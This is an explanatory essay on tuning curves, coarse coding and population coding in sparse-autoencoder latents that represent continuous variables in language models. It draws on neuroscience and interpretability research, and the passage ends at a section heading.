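# Tuning curves and coarse coding in sparse-dictionary latents that cover a continuous variable

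## What does it mean to say that a latent has a tuning curve?

In neuroscience, a tuning curve is a plot of a neuron's average firing rate against some property of the stimulus, such as the angle of an edge or the position of an animal in a room. *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding* (Butts and Goldman, 2006) describes it as the standard tool for characterising sensory neurons. Researchers who study artificial neural networks have begun to draw the same plot for *latents*, the units of a sparse dictionary trained to describe a network's internal activity. When a network represents a continuous quantity, such as a year or a temperature, the dictionary often contains a family of latents that each respond to a limited range of values.

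### Activation vectors and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, the *activation vector*, and updates that list layer by layer. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its output to the vector, and interpretability researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. In Llama 3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, the stream has 4,096 entries per token. Later layers receive information from earlier ones only through these vectors, so a model that tracks a quantity across layers has to store it there in some form.

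Single neurons make poor units of description. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The likely cause is superposition: a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept has its own direction in activation space and few concepts are present at once. To find the directions, they trained a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a separate small network that rebuilds activation vectors from a few active latents at a time. Latent $i$ computes its activation $f_i$ from the vector $\mathbf{x}$, and the decoder then adds up one direction per active latent:

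$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+b_i\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the latent's encoder direction, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its decoder direction (of length one), and $\mathbf{b}_d$ and $b_i$ are learned offsets. ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero, so a latent stays silent unless the vector extends far enough along $\mathbf{w}_i$. Training adjusts all of these quantities to minimise the following loss, averaged over a large number of activation vectors:

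$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The first term measures reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is proportional to the total activation of the latents, with $\lambda$ setting its weight. Neither term depends on what the rest of the language model does with $\mathbf{x}$. The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely had 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons, and they trained it on 8 billion vectors.

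Several related designs appear in the literature on tuning curves. A TopK autoencoder drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations for each input. A JumpReLU autoencoder gives each latent a threshold, passes values above it unchanged, and penalises the number of active latents instead of their summed activation. A crosscoder encodes the activation vectors of several layers in one shared set of latents and reconstructs all of them from that set. A transcoder predicts the output of one network component, usually a feedforward block, from that component's input.

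### Why a continuous variable can trace a curve

SAEs rest on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction, and that the activation vector extends further along it when the concept is more strongly present. This suits a concept like Korean text, but placing larger values further out along one direction works badly for a quantity with many values, as Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. Their example is how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, tracks the number of characters since the last line break, for counts up to 150. The vectors for 41 and 42 must be some minimum distance apart for the model to distinguish them above the noise. With 150 such steps along a single ray, the vector for the largest count would be far longer than the vector for the smallest, and transformers normalise the length of their vectors before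 most computations, which removes most of that difference. A separate dimension for every count would keep the counts apart but would use up 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through a few dimensions is a compromise, since it can keep the vectors similar in length and neighbouring counts far enough apart to distinguish.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream at each of 150 character counts and found that the averages form a twisting curve, close to a helix when plotted along the three directions of greatest variance. A linear regression from the residual stream to the count still reached an $R^2$ of 0.985. Such a high $R^2$ doesn't show that the averages lie on a straight line, because the regression needs only one direction along which position increases steadily with the count, just as height increases as you climb a spiral staircase.

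Researchers call such a curve (or surface, where two quantities vary) a *feature manifold*. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah distinguishes the value of such a feature from its intensity. Scaling the vector changes how strongly the feature is present, and moving at right angles to that changes its value. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses "manifold" for curved, low-dimensional structures on which activations appear to lie, and leaves open whether real activations meet the formal mathematical definition.

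In *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021) distinguish two measures of a manifold's dimensionality. The *intrinsic dimension* is the smallest number of continuous variables that can label every point, and the *embedding dimension* is the number of dimensions of the surrounding space that the manifold occupies. One angle labels every point on a ring, so its intrinsic dimension is one. A flat ring occupies two dimensions, and a warped ring occupies three or more. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku has intrinsic dimension one and, by the measure that Gurnee and colleagues chose, embedding dimension six, because six principal components account for 95% of the variance among the 150 averages. A lower cutoff, such as the 80% that Jazayeri and Ostojic mention as a common choice in neuroscience, would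 give six or fewer.

Curvature bears on tuning because of the shape of the encoder. The *receptive field* of a latent is the set of inputs on which it is active, and Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show that for ReLU and JumpReLU latents this set is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. A straight line crosses a flat boundary at most once. Along the line, then, a ReLU latent's activation can grow from the crossing onwards but cannot rise and fall again. A circle can cross the boundary twice. If the value $\varphi$ sits at the point $(\cos\varphi, \sin\varphi)$ and the encoder direction points towards $\varphi_0$, the activation is

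$$f(\varphi) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(\varphi-\varphi_0) - c\big)$$

where $c$ comes from the offsets. For $c$ between 0 and 1 this is a bump that peaks at $\varphi_0$ and reaches zero at a distance of $\arccos c$ on either side. Suppose the seven days of the week lie at equal distances on the circle, about 51 degrees apart, and $c$ is 0.5. A latent that points towards Wednesday responds fully on Wednesday, at about a quarter of that strength on Tuesday and Thursday, and otherwise not at all. With $c$ at 0.7 it responds on Wednesday only. TopK latents behave differently because they compete: a latent can drop out when others overtake it, so a bump can appear even along a straight line, and a bump alone is no proof of a curve.

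### How to measure one

To measure a tuning curve, a researcher starts with inputs for which the value of the variable is known. Templates are an easy way to get them. Bhalla and colleagues ran Llama 3.1-8B on 150 sentences that each stated a temperature and 199 that each stated a year, and recorded the activation vector at the last token in layer 19. Gurnee and colleagues instead took ordinary prose, removed the line breaks and put them back at fixed widths, which gave them a character count for every token.

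The researcher then runs the encoder on every recorded vector, sorts the inputs into bins by value, and averages each latent's activation within each bin. For latent $i$ and a bin $B$ with $n_B$ inputs, the tuning curve has the height

$$T_i(B) = \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in B} f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

and the average includes the inputs on which the latent was silent. The numbers in this table are invented, for three latents and a temperature in degrees Fahrenheit.

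| Latent | 0–19 | 20–39 | 40–59 | 60–79 | 80–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

Latent B peaks at 40–59. Its width is three bins if we count every bin where it is above zero, and two if we count only those where it reaches at least half its maximum. A and C peak in the outermost bins, so their true peaks may lie beyond the temperatures in the sample. A and B overlap from 20 to 59, and B and C from 40 to 79. This overlap helps identify the temperature. An activation of about 1.2 in B fits 20–39 as well as 60–79, and the activity of A or C distinguishes the two ranges. Coarse coding uses this principle to encode a precise value with several broadly tuned units. To compare latents of different heights, Gurnee and colleagues divide each latent's activation by its maximum.

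A table like this doesn't show how activations vary around each average. The 3.0 for latent B could come from a steady activation of 3.0, or from an activation of 6.0 on half the inputs and zero on the rest. The curve's shape also depends on the width of the bins. Bhalla and colleagues found that some latents that respond to years follow the last digit and become active once every ten years. One-year bins show that pattern as a row of peaks, whereas ten-year bins would average it into a nearly flat line.

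Calling B "the 50-degree latent" after its peak may also mislead. Neuroscientists have long argued over naming neurons this way, because a neuron's response hardly changes near its peak, and small differences between stimuli are easiest to detect where the curve is steep. Butts and Goldman found that the stimuli a neuron identifies best depend on how noisy its response is. For a model neuron with a bell-shaped curve and little noise, these stimuli lay 37 degrees of angle to either side of the peak. When they quadrupled the noise, the best-identified stimulus was at the peak itself. We can't tell from the averages alone whether latents behave like the low-noise neuron or the high-noise one.

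### The weak and the strong claim

The *weak claim* about such a family is that its latents respond to localized, overlapping ranges of the variable, so their joint activity indicates the value. A set of tuning curves can establish this claim, because it is about measurements. The *strong claim* is that the network itself stores the variable in these localized pieces, and that its later layers use them as separate units.

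Much work assumes something like the strong claim. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that researchers commonly interpret latents as features that the model uses in its computation. Bricken and colleagues (2023) were more guarded. They asked whether networks really consist of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They left the question open, but leaned towards the first answer because similar features recurred in different models.

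The split has a precedent in neuroscience. *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (Humphries, 2020) distinguishes two views of methods that summarise the activity of thousands of neurons in a few dimensions. The weak principle treats the summary as a convenient tool, while the strong principle holds that the few dimensions are the signal with which the circuit computes. At its most extreme, Humphries's strong principle makes the tuning of single neurons a by-product of the joint signal, whereas the strong claim about latents treats the individually tuned units as primary. Applied to language models, his strong principle would give priority to the curve that the latents jointly cover over the individual latents.

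The weak claim does not establish the strong one, most directly because latents belong to the dictionary, not the network. Researchers train the dictionary after the network, on activation vectors recorded from it, with a loss that rewards sparse reconstruction. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs to reconstruct a toy circle and found that the SAEs could slightly lower their loss by *tiling* it, or covering it with latents that each respond to a limited stretch. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that standard SAEs also assign latents to local regions of synthetic spheres and helices. None of these shapes is divided into pieces, so the dictionary alone can produce localized tuning, though this does not show that it does so in a language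 model.

Even for neurons, which are actual parts of a network, a tuning curve doesn't show that the network uses the response. In the model of recurrent networks in *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025), one set of weights determines how a neuron responds to the circuit's internal variables, and a different set determines what the neuron contributes to them. The tuning curve depends only on the first set, so a neuron can have a clear curve and contribute almost nothing to those variables.

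Nor would it be enough to show that each latent has some effect on the output. Suppose a later layer reads the whole curve through a single direction $\mathbf{u}$ and makes no use of separate pieces. If the reconstruction is good, then

$$\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)$$

and every active latent whose decoder direction is not at right angles to $\mathbf{u}$ receives a share of the effect. The shares follow from the algebra of the decomposition. Someone who wants to defend the strong claim needs evidence that the network treats the stretches of the curve as separate quantities.

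A description is *faithful* if the network's own computation depends on the units it names. For a family of tuned latents, this means that later layers use the localized pieces in some way that the curve as a whole does not already account for. A property of the latents is an *artifact* if it results from how researchers built and trained the dictionary, and would appear even if nothing in the network corresponded to it. Accurate reconstruction does not distinguish between the two. As Bhalla and colleagues point out, an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry, and the open question is how it divides that geometry among its latents. Tuning curves could also be faithful even if a sparsity penalty helped to produce them, because the penalty could push latents towards localized ranges in a network that does use localized ranges.

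## How can many broadly tuned units encode one precise value?

The idea that broadly tuned units can encode precise values is decades older than sparse autoencoders. Its two main forms are coarse coding, in which units are either on or off, and population coding, in which units have graded responses, as latents do. In both, the benefit of broad tuning depends on how many variables the units encode at once.

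### Overlapping zones

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, argue for coarse coding using the example of a dot on a plane. They define the accuracy of a code as the number of different activity patterns that the units go through while the dot moves a standard distance. With 100 on-off units, we could use 50 for horizontal position and 50 for vertical position, so that a dot switches on one unit in each group and the code distinguishes 50 positions along each axis. This fails with two dots, because four units are then on and the pattern doesn't show which horizontal position goes with which vertical one. They call this the binding problem. Giving each unit its own small square of the plane solves it, but 100 units then make a grid of only 10 by 10. In a space of $k$ dimensions, the accuracy of such a grid grows only as the $k$th root of the number of units.

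Coarse coding replaces the small squares with larger zones that overlap. For simplicity, Hinton and colleagues make the zones circular, give them all the same radius $r$, and scatter their centres at random. A dot now switches on every unit whose zone contains it, and the pattern changes whenever the dot crosses the boundary of a zone. The accuracy is therefore proportional to the number of zones that a straight line passes through. A line passes through a zone if the centre of the zone lies within $r$ of the line. On a plane these centres fill a strip whose width is proportional to $r$. In $k$ dimensions they fill a cylinder around the line, and the cross-section of the cylinder has $k-1$ dimensions. With $n$ units, the accuracy $a$ is

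$$a \propto n\,r^{\,k-1}$$

Doubling the radius doubles the accuracy on a plane. In six dimensions, the number Hinton and colleagues give for the features of an edge segment in three-dimensional space, it multiplies the accuracy by 32. The formula assumes that zones are dense. If the dot can enter and leave a zone without crossing another boundary, the pattern returns to what it was before, so the crossings add less accuracy than the formula implies.

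Larger zones help because they keep the units busier. An on-off unit conveys the most information, one bit, when it is on half the time, and a unit with a tiny zone is almost always off. (The training of a sparse autoencoder pushes in the opposite direction, since it rewards reconstructions that use little activity.)

Hinton's *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* gives a version with square cells that is easier to count. A grid of 30 by 30 fine cells would need 900 units at one unit per cell. Three grids of coarse cells can cover the same area, with each coarse cell three times as wide as a fine cell and the grids shifted relative to one another. Each coarse grid needs about 100 units, and the combination of one active unit from each grid identifies a single fine cell, so the code needs about 300 units instead of 900.

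Hinton states that coarse coding does not help in one dimension. Dividing a line into 30 fine intervals takes 30 units. Three shifted rows of coarse intervals, with about ten units each, also take about 30. The formula gives the same result, because $r^{k-1}$ equals 1 when $k$ is 1.

The number of patterns that on-off units can produce is limited because each unit's interval has only two ends, however wide it is. For example, ten units could cover the values from 0 to 100, with centres at 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95. If each interval is 10 wide, neighbouring intervals share a boundary and there are ten distinguishable patterns. Widening the intervals to 15 separates those shared boundaries and gives 19 patterns. Widening them to 25 still gives 19, because the extra width adds no boundaries.

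Most of the variables that researchers have studied in sparse dictionaries, such as a year, a temperature or a character count, are intrinsically one-dimensional. The $k$ in the formula is the intrinsic dimension, so it is still 1 for a curve that bends through six dimensions of activation space. The 1986 argument therefore gives no reason for a latent that responds to years to be broadly tuned.

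### What overlap costs

Broad intervals also make it harder to represent two values at the same time. In the example with ten units and intervals 25 wide, the value 19 switches on the units centred on 15 and 25, and the value 31 switches on those centred on 25 and 35. If both values are present, all three units are on, which is the same pattern that the single value 25 produces. With intervals 10 wide, the values 19 and 31 switch on the units at 15 and 35 and leave the unit at 25 off, so the pair can't be confused with the value 25.

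Hinton describes this as trading resolution for accuracy. Accuracy is how little a point has to move before the pattern changes, and resolution is how close two points can be and still appear as two. Hinton and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, making the zones about as wide as the distance between values that occur together. If each unit's activity reflects how many values fall in its zone, the code can handle a few close neighbours, but not many. How much the lost resolution matters depends on the variable. A token has only one character count, so there is no second value to confuse it with, but a sentence that compares two nearby years could in principle cause such confusion.

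Coarse coding also limits how differently the rest of the network can respond to nearby values. If each active unit adds its own fixed contribution to the next stage, nearby values have similar effects because they activate mostly the same units. Hinton and colleagues conclude that coarse coding is useful only when the right effect for a value is roughly the average of the right effects for its neighbours. They expect this condition to hold for spatial tasks at a fine enough scale, but it would fail for a network that has to treat 49 and 50 quite differently. They also note that coarseness tends to increase whenever coarse representations interact, and suggest that units within a representation may have to inhibit one another to prevent this.

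### Reading a value from graded responses

The best-known demonstration of a population code used graded firing rates. In *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986) recorded from neurons in the arm area of the primate motor cortex. Each neuron was only broadly tuned to the direction of a reach in three-dimensional space, yet the animals moved their arms precisely. To explain this, Georgopoulos and colleagues represented each neuron as a vector along its preferred direction, weighted by how much its activity changed during the movement, and added the vectors. The sum, called the *population vector*, pointed in the direction of the movement. A follow-up, *Primate motor cortex and free arm movements to visual targets* (Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz, 1988), described such a code for 475 directionally tuned cells.

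Place cells in the brain's hippocampus are another example. Each one fires mainly while the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings, and cells with overlapping fields together indicate the animal's location more precisely than any one cell could.

For a single quantity, the counterpart of the population vector is a weighted mean. If unit $n$ has its peak at $s_n$ and responds with activity $r_n$, the estimate is

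$$\hat{s} = \frac{\sum_n s_n r_n}{\sum_n r_n}$$

Consider two invented units with triangular tuning curves centred on 45 and 55. Each has a height of 1 at its centre and falls in a straight line to zero at a distance of 10 on either side. The value 48 lies 3 away from the first centre and 7 away from the second, so the activations are 0.7 and 0.3. Their weighted mean is

$$\frac{0.7\times 45 + 0.3\times 55}{0.7+0.3} = 48$$

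The estimate is exact for every value between 45 and 55, although each unit responds across a range of 20. It also stays the same if both activations double, as they might when the feature is more intense. With a single unit, a lower activation could result from either a value further from the centre or a less intense feature.

The weighted mean is exact here because the half-width of the triangles equals the distance between their centres. If we widen the triangles to a half-width of 15 and add a unit at 35, the activations for 48 are 0.13, 0.8 and 0.53, and the weighted mean is 47.7. Uneven spacing causes larger errors. If we keep the original triangles but duplicate the unit at 45, the activations are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3, and the estimate drops to 46.8. The units in a learned dictionary are not guaranteed to be evenly spaced and may include near-duplicates, so decoding a value from its latents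 may produce similar errors.

*Maximum likelihood* avoids this bias. This method picks the value under which the observed responses would have been most probable. It needs a model of how responses vary around the tuning curve $h_n(s)$, and a common choice for neurons is the Poisson distribution, in which the variance of a spike count equals its mean. The best estimate is then the $s$ that maximises

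$$\sum_n \big[\, r_n \log h_n(s) - h_n(s)\,\big]$$

Suppose the two original units average 10 spikes at their peaks, and we observe 8 spikes from the unit at 45 and 2 from the unit at 55. Maximum likelihood and the weighted mean both give 47. The two methods agree for these triangular curves but not in general. With the unit at 45 duplicated and counts of 7, 7 and 3, maximum likelihood gives 48, because the calculation includes both copies of the curve at 45.

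Ganguli and Simoncelli (2014), in *Efficient Sensory Encoding and Bayesian Inference with Heterogeneous Neural Populations*, simulated populations with more units at common values than at rare ones. They compared several decoders, including the weighted mean, with the estimate that minimises the average squared error. The weighted mean did reasonably well when spikes were scarce. As the number of neurons grew, its error became orders of magnitude larger than that of the best estimate, because the crowding of units at common values pulled it towards them even when the evidence in the responses was strong. Adjusting the $s_n$ to minimise the error narrowed the gap considerably but did not close it.

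Neither method describes how a brain or a language model uses its own activity. Ganguli and Simoncelli think the brain probably never converts population activity into a single number, and they expect it to compute with the whole pattern instead. Successful decoding by a researcher therefore supports only the weak claim about latents.

### Are narrow curves better than wide ones?

To compare tuning widths, theorists need a measure of precision that doesn't depend on one decoder. The usual choice is *Fisher information*, which measures how sharply the probability of the responses changes as the value changes. For independent units with Poisson noise it has a simple form:

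$$I(s) = \sum_n \frac{h_n'(s)^2}{h_n(s)}$$

The numerator is the squared slope of each tuning curve. The denominator is the unit's mean response, which for Poisson noise is also its variance. A unit contributes a lot where its slope is large compared with the noise. No unbiased estimate can have a standard deviation below $1/\sqrt{I(s)}$. For the triangles at 45 and 55 with peaks of 10 spikes, $I(48)$ is about 0.48, so the smallest possible standard deviation is about 1.4. Raising the peaks to 40 spikes would halve that minimum.

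If every curve becomes $w$ times as wide, with the heights and the number of units unchanged, each slope shrinks by a factor of $w$ and its square by a factor of $w^2$. The number of curves covering any given value grows by a factor of $w$ on a line and $w^k$ in $k$ dimensions. Fisher information about each coordinate therefore changes by a factor of $w^{k-2}$. The table compares the effect of doubling the width on these units with its effect on on-off units.

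| Variables encoded at once ($k$) | Accuracy of on-off units | Fisher information of noisy graded units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unchanged | halved |
| 2 | doubled | unchanged |
| 3 | × 4 | doubled |
| 6 | × 32 | × 16 |

Zhang and Sejnowski (1999), in *Neuronal Tuning*, derived a general rule for how Fisher information scales with tuning width. The rule holds for any shape of tuning curve and any distribution of spikes, and it allows for some correlated noise. The scaling depends on the number of variables that the population encodes, and they call this dependence universal. It explains why earlier work could reach opposite conclusions about whether sharp tuning is good.

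For one-dimensional variables the rule favours narrow curves, but the scaling argument behind it applies only while the curves overlap. If the triangles at 45 and 55 had a half-width of 4, neither unit would respond to 50. The range of the variable also matters. In *Optimal neuronal tuning for finite stimulus spaces*, Brown and Bäcker (2006) repeated the analysis for variables with a limited range and found that narrow tuning was better in one and two dimensions, and that there was an optimal width in three or more.

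Pouget and colleagues (1999), in *Narrow vs Wide Tuning Curves*, objected to the question itself. They argued that the common belief in sharpening rested on faulty analysis or on wrong assumptions about noise, and that no general answer exists because everything depends on how the noise covaries between units. The triangles show why. Suppose that noise adds 0.1 to both activations for 48, making them 0.8 and 0.4. The weighted mean is then 48.3. If the noise instead adds 0.1 to the first and takes 0.1 from the second, they become 0.8 and 0.2, and the estimate moves to 47. Noise that pushes neighbours in opposite directions looks like a change in the value, while noise that they share mostly does not. For a broad class of noise models, Ganguli and Simoncelli write the Fisher information as

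$$I(s) = \mathbf{h}'(s)^{\top}\,\Sigma(s)^{-1}\,\mathbf{h}'(s)$$

where $\mathbf{h}'(s)$ lists the slopes of all the tuning curves and $\Sigma(s)$ is the covariance matrix of the responses. If whatever makes the curves narrower also changes $\Sigma$, the slopes alone can't settle whether the code has improved.

Both positions seem right to us within their own assumptions. Zhang and Sejnowski's scaling describes what happens to the slopes and the overlap, and Pouget and colleagues object that real noise need not stay fixed while these change. The noise in latents therefore has to be measured. A language model produces the same activations each time it processes the same text, but a latent's response to the year 1950 still varies from one sentence to another. Butts and Goldman count this variation as noise, since their definition includes any aspect of the stimulus that the tuning curve leaves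 out. A researcher could estimate $\Sigma$ for a family of latents from many sentences that mention the same year. Without that estimate, we have little basis for saying whether the latents' widths help or hurt precision.

### The peak and the slope

Fisher information quantifies the earlier point that a unit separates neighbouring values best on the slope of its tuning curve. A unit with a Gaussian tuning curve of standard deviation $\sigma$ and Poisson noise contributes no Fisher information at its peak and the most at about $1.4\sigma$ from the peak, slightly beyond the steepest point of the curve.

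Butts and Goldman found that the best-identified stimulus moves to the peak of the tuning curve under heavy noise. This differs from the Fisher information result because Fisher information measures only how well neighbouring values can be discriminated. Butts and Goldman used the *stimulus-specific information*, which is how much the responses to a given stimulus reduce, on average, the uncertainty about which of all possible stimuli was presented. It reflects both fine discrimination, which separates a stimulus from its neighbours and works best on the slope, and coarse discrimination, which separates it from everything outside the unit's range. Coarse discrimination works best at the peak, where the response stands out most from background activity. Noise disrupts fine discrimination first, so the best-identified stimulus moves from the slope to the peak as noise increases.

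Both regimes occur in realistic models of neurons. Butts and Goldman found that a neuron in the primary visual cortex with the average firing rate of its population best encoded the orientation at its peak. With three times the firing rate, and so less relative noise, it best encoded orientations on its slope, though the peak was nearly as good. They then studied four cricket neurons that respond to wind direction, with peaks 90 degrees apart, and calculated what one neuron added to the other three. At the measured noise level, it added most on its slopes. At three times that noise, it added most where its curve crossed those of its neighbours, and at five times, it added most at its peak. Alone, the same neuron had already switched to its peak at three times the noise. The switch took more noise in the group because the other neurons help to average the noise out.

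The task also matters. When Butts and Goldman's model neuron only had to distinguish two directions 6 degrees apart, the slope of its tuning curve was most informative at every noise level they tried, but the peak was most informative for distinguishing opposite directions. So the most informative value for a unit depends on the noise, the other units that cover the same range, and which values have to be distinguished, none of which the tuning curve shows.

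### Why widths differ along one variable

So far, all the curves in a family have had the same width, but in sensory systems the widths often differ. Receptive fields also widen at larger values in the latents of some language models. One possible explanation is the *efficient coding* hypothesis, which holds that sensory systems evolved to convey as much information as possible about the environment with limited resources, so they should devote more of those resources to common values.

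Ganguli and Simoncelli turned this into a calculation. Let $p(s)$ be how often each value occurs. The population has a fixed number of neurons $N$ and a fixed average total of $R$ spikes per second. Two functions describe how it spends them: the density $d(s)$, which is the number of tuning curves per unit of the variable, and the gain $g(s)$, which is their height. Ganguli and Simoncelli assume that neighbouring curves always overlap by the same proportion, so curves are narrower wherever they are denser. Doubling the density then doubles the slopes and leaves the number of curves over each value unchanged, and the Fisher information is approximately

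$$I(s) \propto d(s)^2\, g(s)$$

They wanted to maximise mutual information, which is the average amount that the responses reveal about the value. Because it is hard to compute, they maximised a lower bound based on the average of $\log I(s)$. Brunel and Nadal (1998), in *Mutual information, Fisher information, and population coding*, had shown that the two kinds of information are closely related in large populations. The solution is

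$$d(s) = N\,p(s), \qquad g(s) = R$$

The benefit of adding a neuron near $s$ is proportional to $p(s)/d(s)$, and the best allocation makes this benefit equal everywhere. Common values therefore get more neurons with narrower curves, all neurons have the same height, and each neuron covers an equal share of the probability. The smallest difference an observer could detect is inversely proportional to $p(s)$.

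Suppose that $p(s)$ is proportional to $1/s$, so that a value twice as large is half as common. The ranges 10–20, 20–40 and 40–80 are then equally probable. Each gets the same number of neurons, and the curves double in width from one range to the next. The smallest detectable difference also grows in proportion to $s$. This matches Weber's law, which psychologists have found in human perception of many quantities.

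The exact relationship depends on the goal. If the population minimises a bound on squared error instead of maximising information, the density is proportional to $\sqrt{p(s)}$. In the example, the curves would widen with the square root of $s$, so a fourfold increase in the value would only double the width. Ganguli and Simoncelli solve the problem for a family of goals, across which the density can be proportional to $p(s)$ raised to any power above one third. They see this flexibility as an advantage, since measurements could reveal which goal fits a given brain area. But this flexibility also makes the theory easy to fit after the fact. Widening at rarer values is weak evidence for efficient coding unless someone has measured $p(s)$ separately and committed to a goal in advance.

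Ganguli and Simoncelli also assume the link between density and width, partly because it makes the problem solvable. Their theory covers one variable at a time, and they point out that real neurons respond to several. The Fisher approximation can be poor for small populations or low spike counts. Ganguli and Simoncelli report preliminary evidence that the predictions agree with data for various visual and auditory attributes.

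They conjecture that a population of neurons would reach nearly the same arrangement, without solving this optimisation directly, if its neurons followed a few simple rules: keep the mean and variance of responses equal across neurons, leave no gaps in coverage, and allow only modest redundancy. If so, the pattern could arise in any system that learns from the frequencies in its data under similar constraints. A language model learns from text in which some years and numbers are far more common than others, and researchers train its sparse dictionary on activations from similarly uneven text. Narrower curves at common values could therefore come from training either the model or the dictionary.

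## Which latents in trained models have tuning curves, and how are they found?

The clearest family of tuned latents that researchers have described is in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where ten latents cover the number of characters since the last line break. Open-weight models have similar families for years, days of the week and positions in a line. Some latents in these families have tuning curves that aren't a single smooth bump. For at least one variable, the size of a number, a search found no orderly family.

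### Ten latents for the character count

In text wrapped at a fixed width, a language model has to predict a line break whenever the next word would not fit, so it must keep track of how long the current line already is. Gurnee and colleagues traced which latents contributed to one such prediction in Haiku. They noticed two, active on the last word of the prompt, that seemed to respond to counts of 35–55 and 45–65. To find the rest of the family, they wrapped prose at 28 widths between 15 and 150 characters and computed the mean activation of each latent at each count. Their crosscoder had 10 million latents, and they looked for those whose mean activation varied strongly from count to count. For a latent with the tuning curve $T_i$ over $M$ bins, this *between-bin variance* is

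$$V_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{B}\big(T_i(B)-\bar{T}_i\big)^2$$

where $\bar{T}_i$ is the average height of the curve. Ten latents combined a large variance with a smooth curve.

Each of the ten latents rises and falls over its own stretch of the line. Neighbouring stretches overlap, so two or three latents are active at a time, and the stretches get longer as the count grows. Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the residual stream from these ten latents alone. The averages of the rebuilt vectors stayed close to the true curve across all 150 counts, with mild kinks near the latents' decoder directions.

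Some of this regularity comes from the search. Gurnee and colleagues selected latents for smoothness, so the smoothness of the ten curves is not a separate finding. The variance criterion also favours broad curves. If a latent has height $h$ in a fraction $q$ of the bins and is silent in the rest, its variance is $h^2q(1-q)$. A latent covering 30 of the 150 counts would score 24 times as high as an equally tall latent covering one, so a search of this kind could easily miss latents for single counts. But neither criterion guarantees a good reconstruction, and the reconstruction shows that ten broad latents are enough to recover the curve, whatever else the crosscoder contains.

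The widening fits the efficient coding hypothesis, because every line passes through the small counts and only long lines reach the large ones. It also appeared without a sparse dictionary, in the responses of a classifier that Gurnee and colleagues trained to choose the correct count out of 150. The classifier's typical error was about 5 characters, which suggests that the model's estimate of the count is imprecise. But small counts are also more common in the wrapped text that Gurnee and colleagues analyzed, so we can't tell from the classifier whether the widening comes from the model's training or from uneven data in the analysis.

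### Does the family depend on the dictionary?

Gurnee and colleagues compared crosscoders of three sizes and found that the character-count latents had very similar receptive fields in all of them, including the gradual widening. The decoder directions were also fairly consistent. The researchers call this division of the curve "in some sense *canonical*" and suggest that the start of the line anchors it, since no count is below zero. The larger crosscoders did not keep cutting the curve into finer pieces, which Michaud, Gorton and McGrath had worried could happen with larger dictionaries in their work on feature manifolds.

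Larger dictionaries did divide the family in another way. Three latents responded to the same range of roughly 20 to 45 characters, but under different conditions. One was active at any line width, one mainly in text with long lines, and one mainly near the end of the line. A tuning curve for character count alone would make them look like near-duplicates.

Agreement between three crosscoders shows that the family is stable when the dictionary size changes, but all three share a design and a training objective, so a different method might not find the same latents. Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of several designs trained on Llama 3.1-8B and found that decoder directions matched only weakly from one SAE to another. Activations matched strongly when the inputs came from a single manifold, such as the days of the week. Different SAEs thus captured the same layout of a variable with different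 latents.

Haiku has other families of this kind. Latents on line-break tokens respond to the width of the preceding line, and others respond to the number of characters remaining before the line is full. In markdown tables, some latents specialise in particular rows and others in particular columns. The latents for the length of a single token cover overlapping notions of short, medium and long words, but on some common tokens none of them is active, a gap that a plot of averages would hide. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that latents dedicated to those tokens have absorbed the length information.

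Gurnee and colleagues cite the curve detectors of InceptionV1, an image classifier, as a precedent. Nick Cammarata and colleagues described these in 2020 as individual neurons that each respond to curved edges within a limited range of orientations, and Liv Gorton later used sparse autoencoders to find more of them. Because the original detectors are neurons, no dictionary created their tuning, so a network can form localized pieces on its own. The comparison to language models is limited, though, because InceptionV1 applies a ReLU to each neuron separately, which gives single neurons a special role, and a language model's residual stream has no comparable units.

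### Years, days and colours in Llama 3.1-8B

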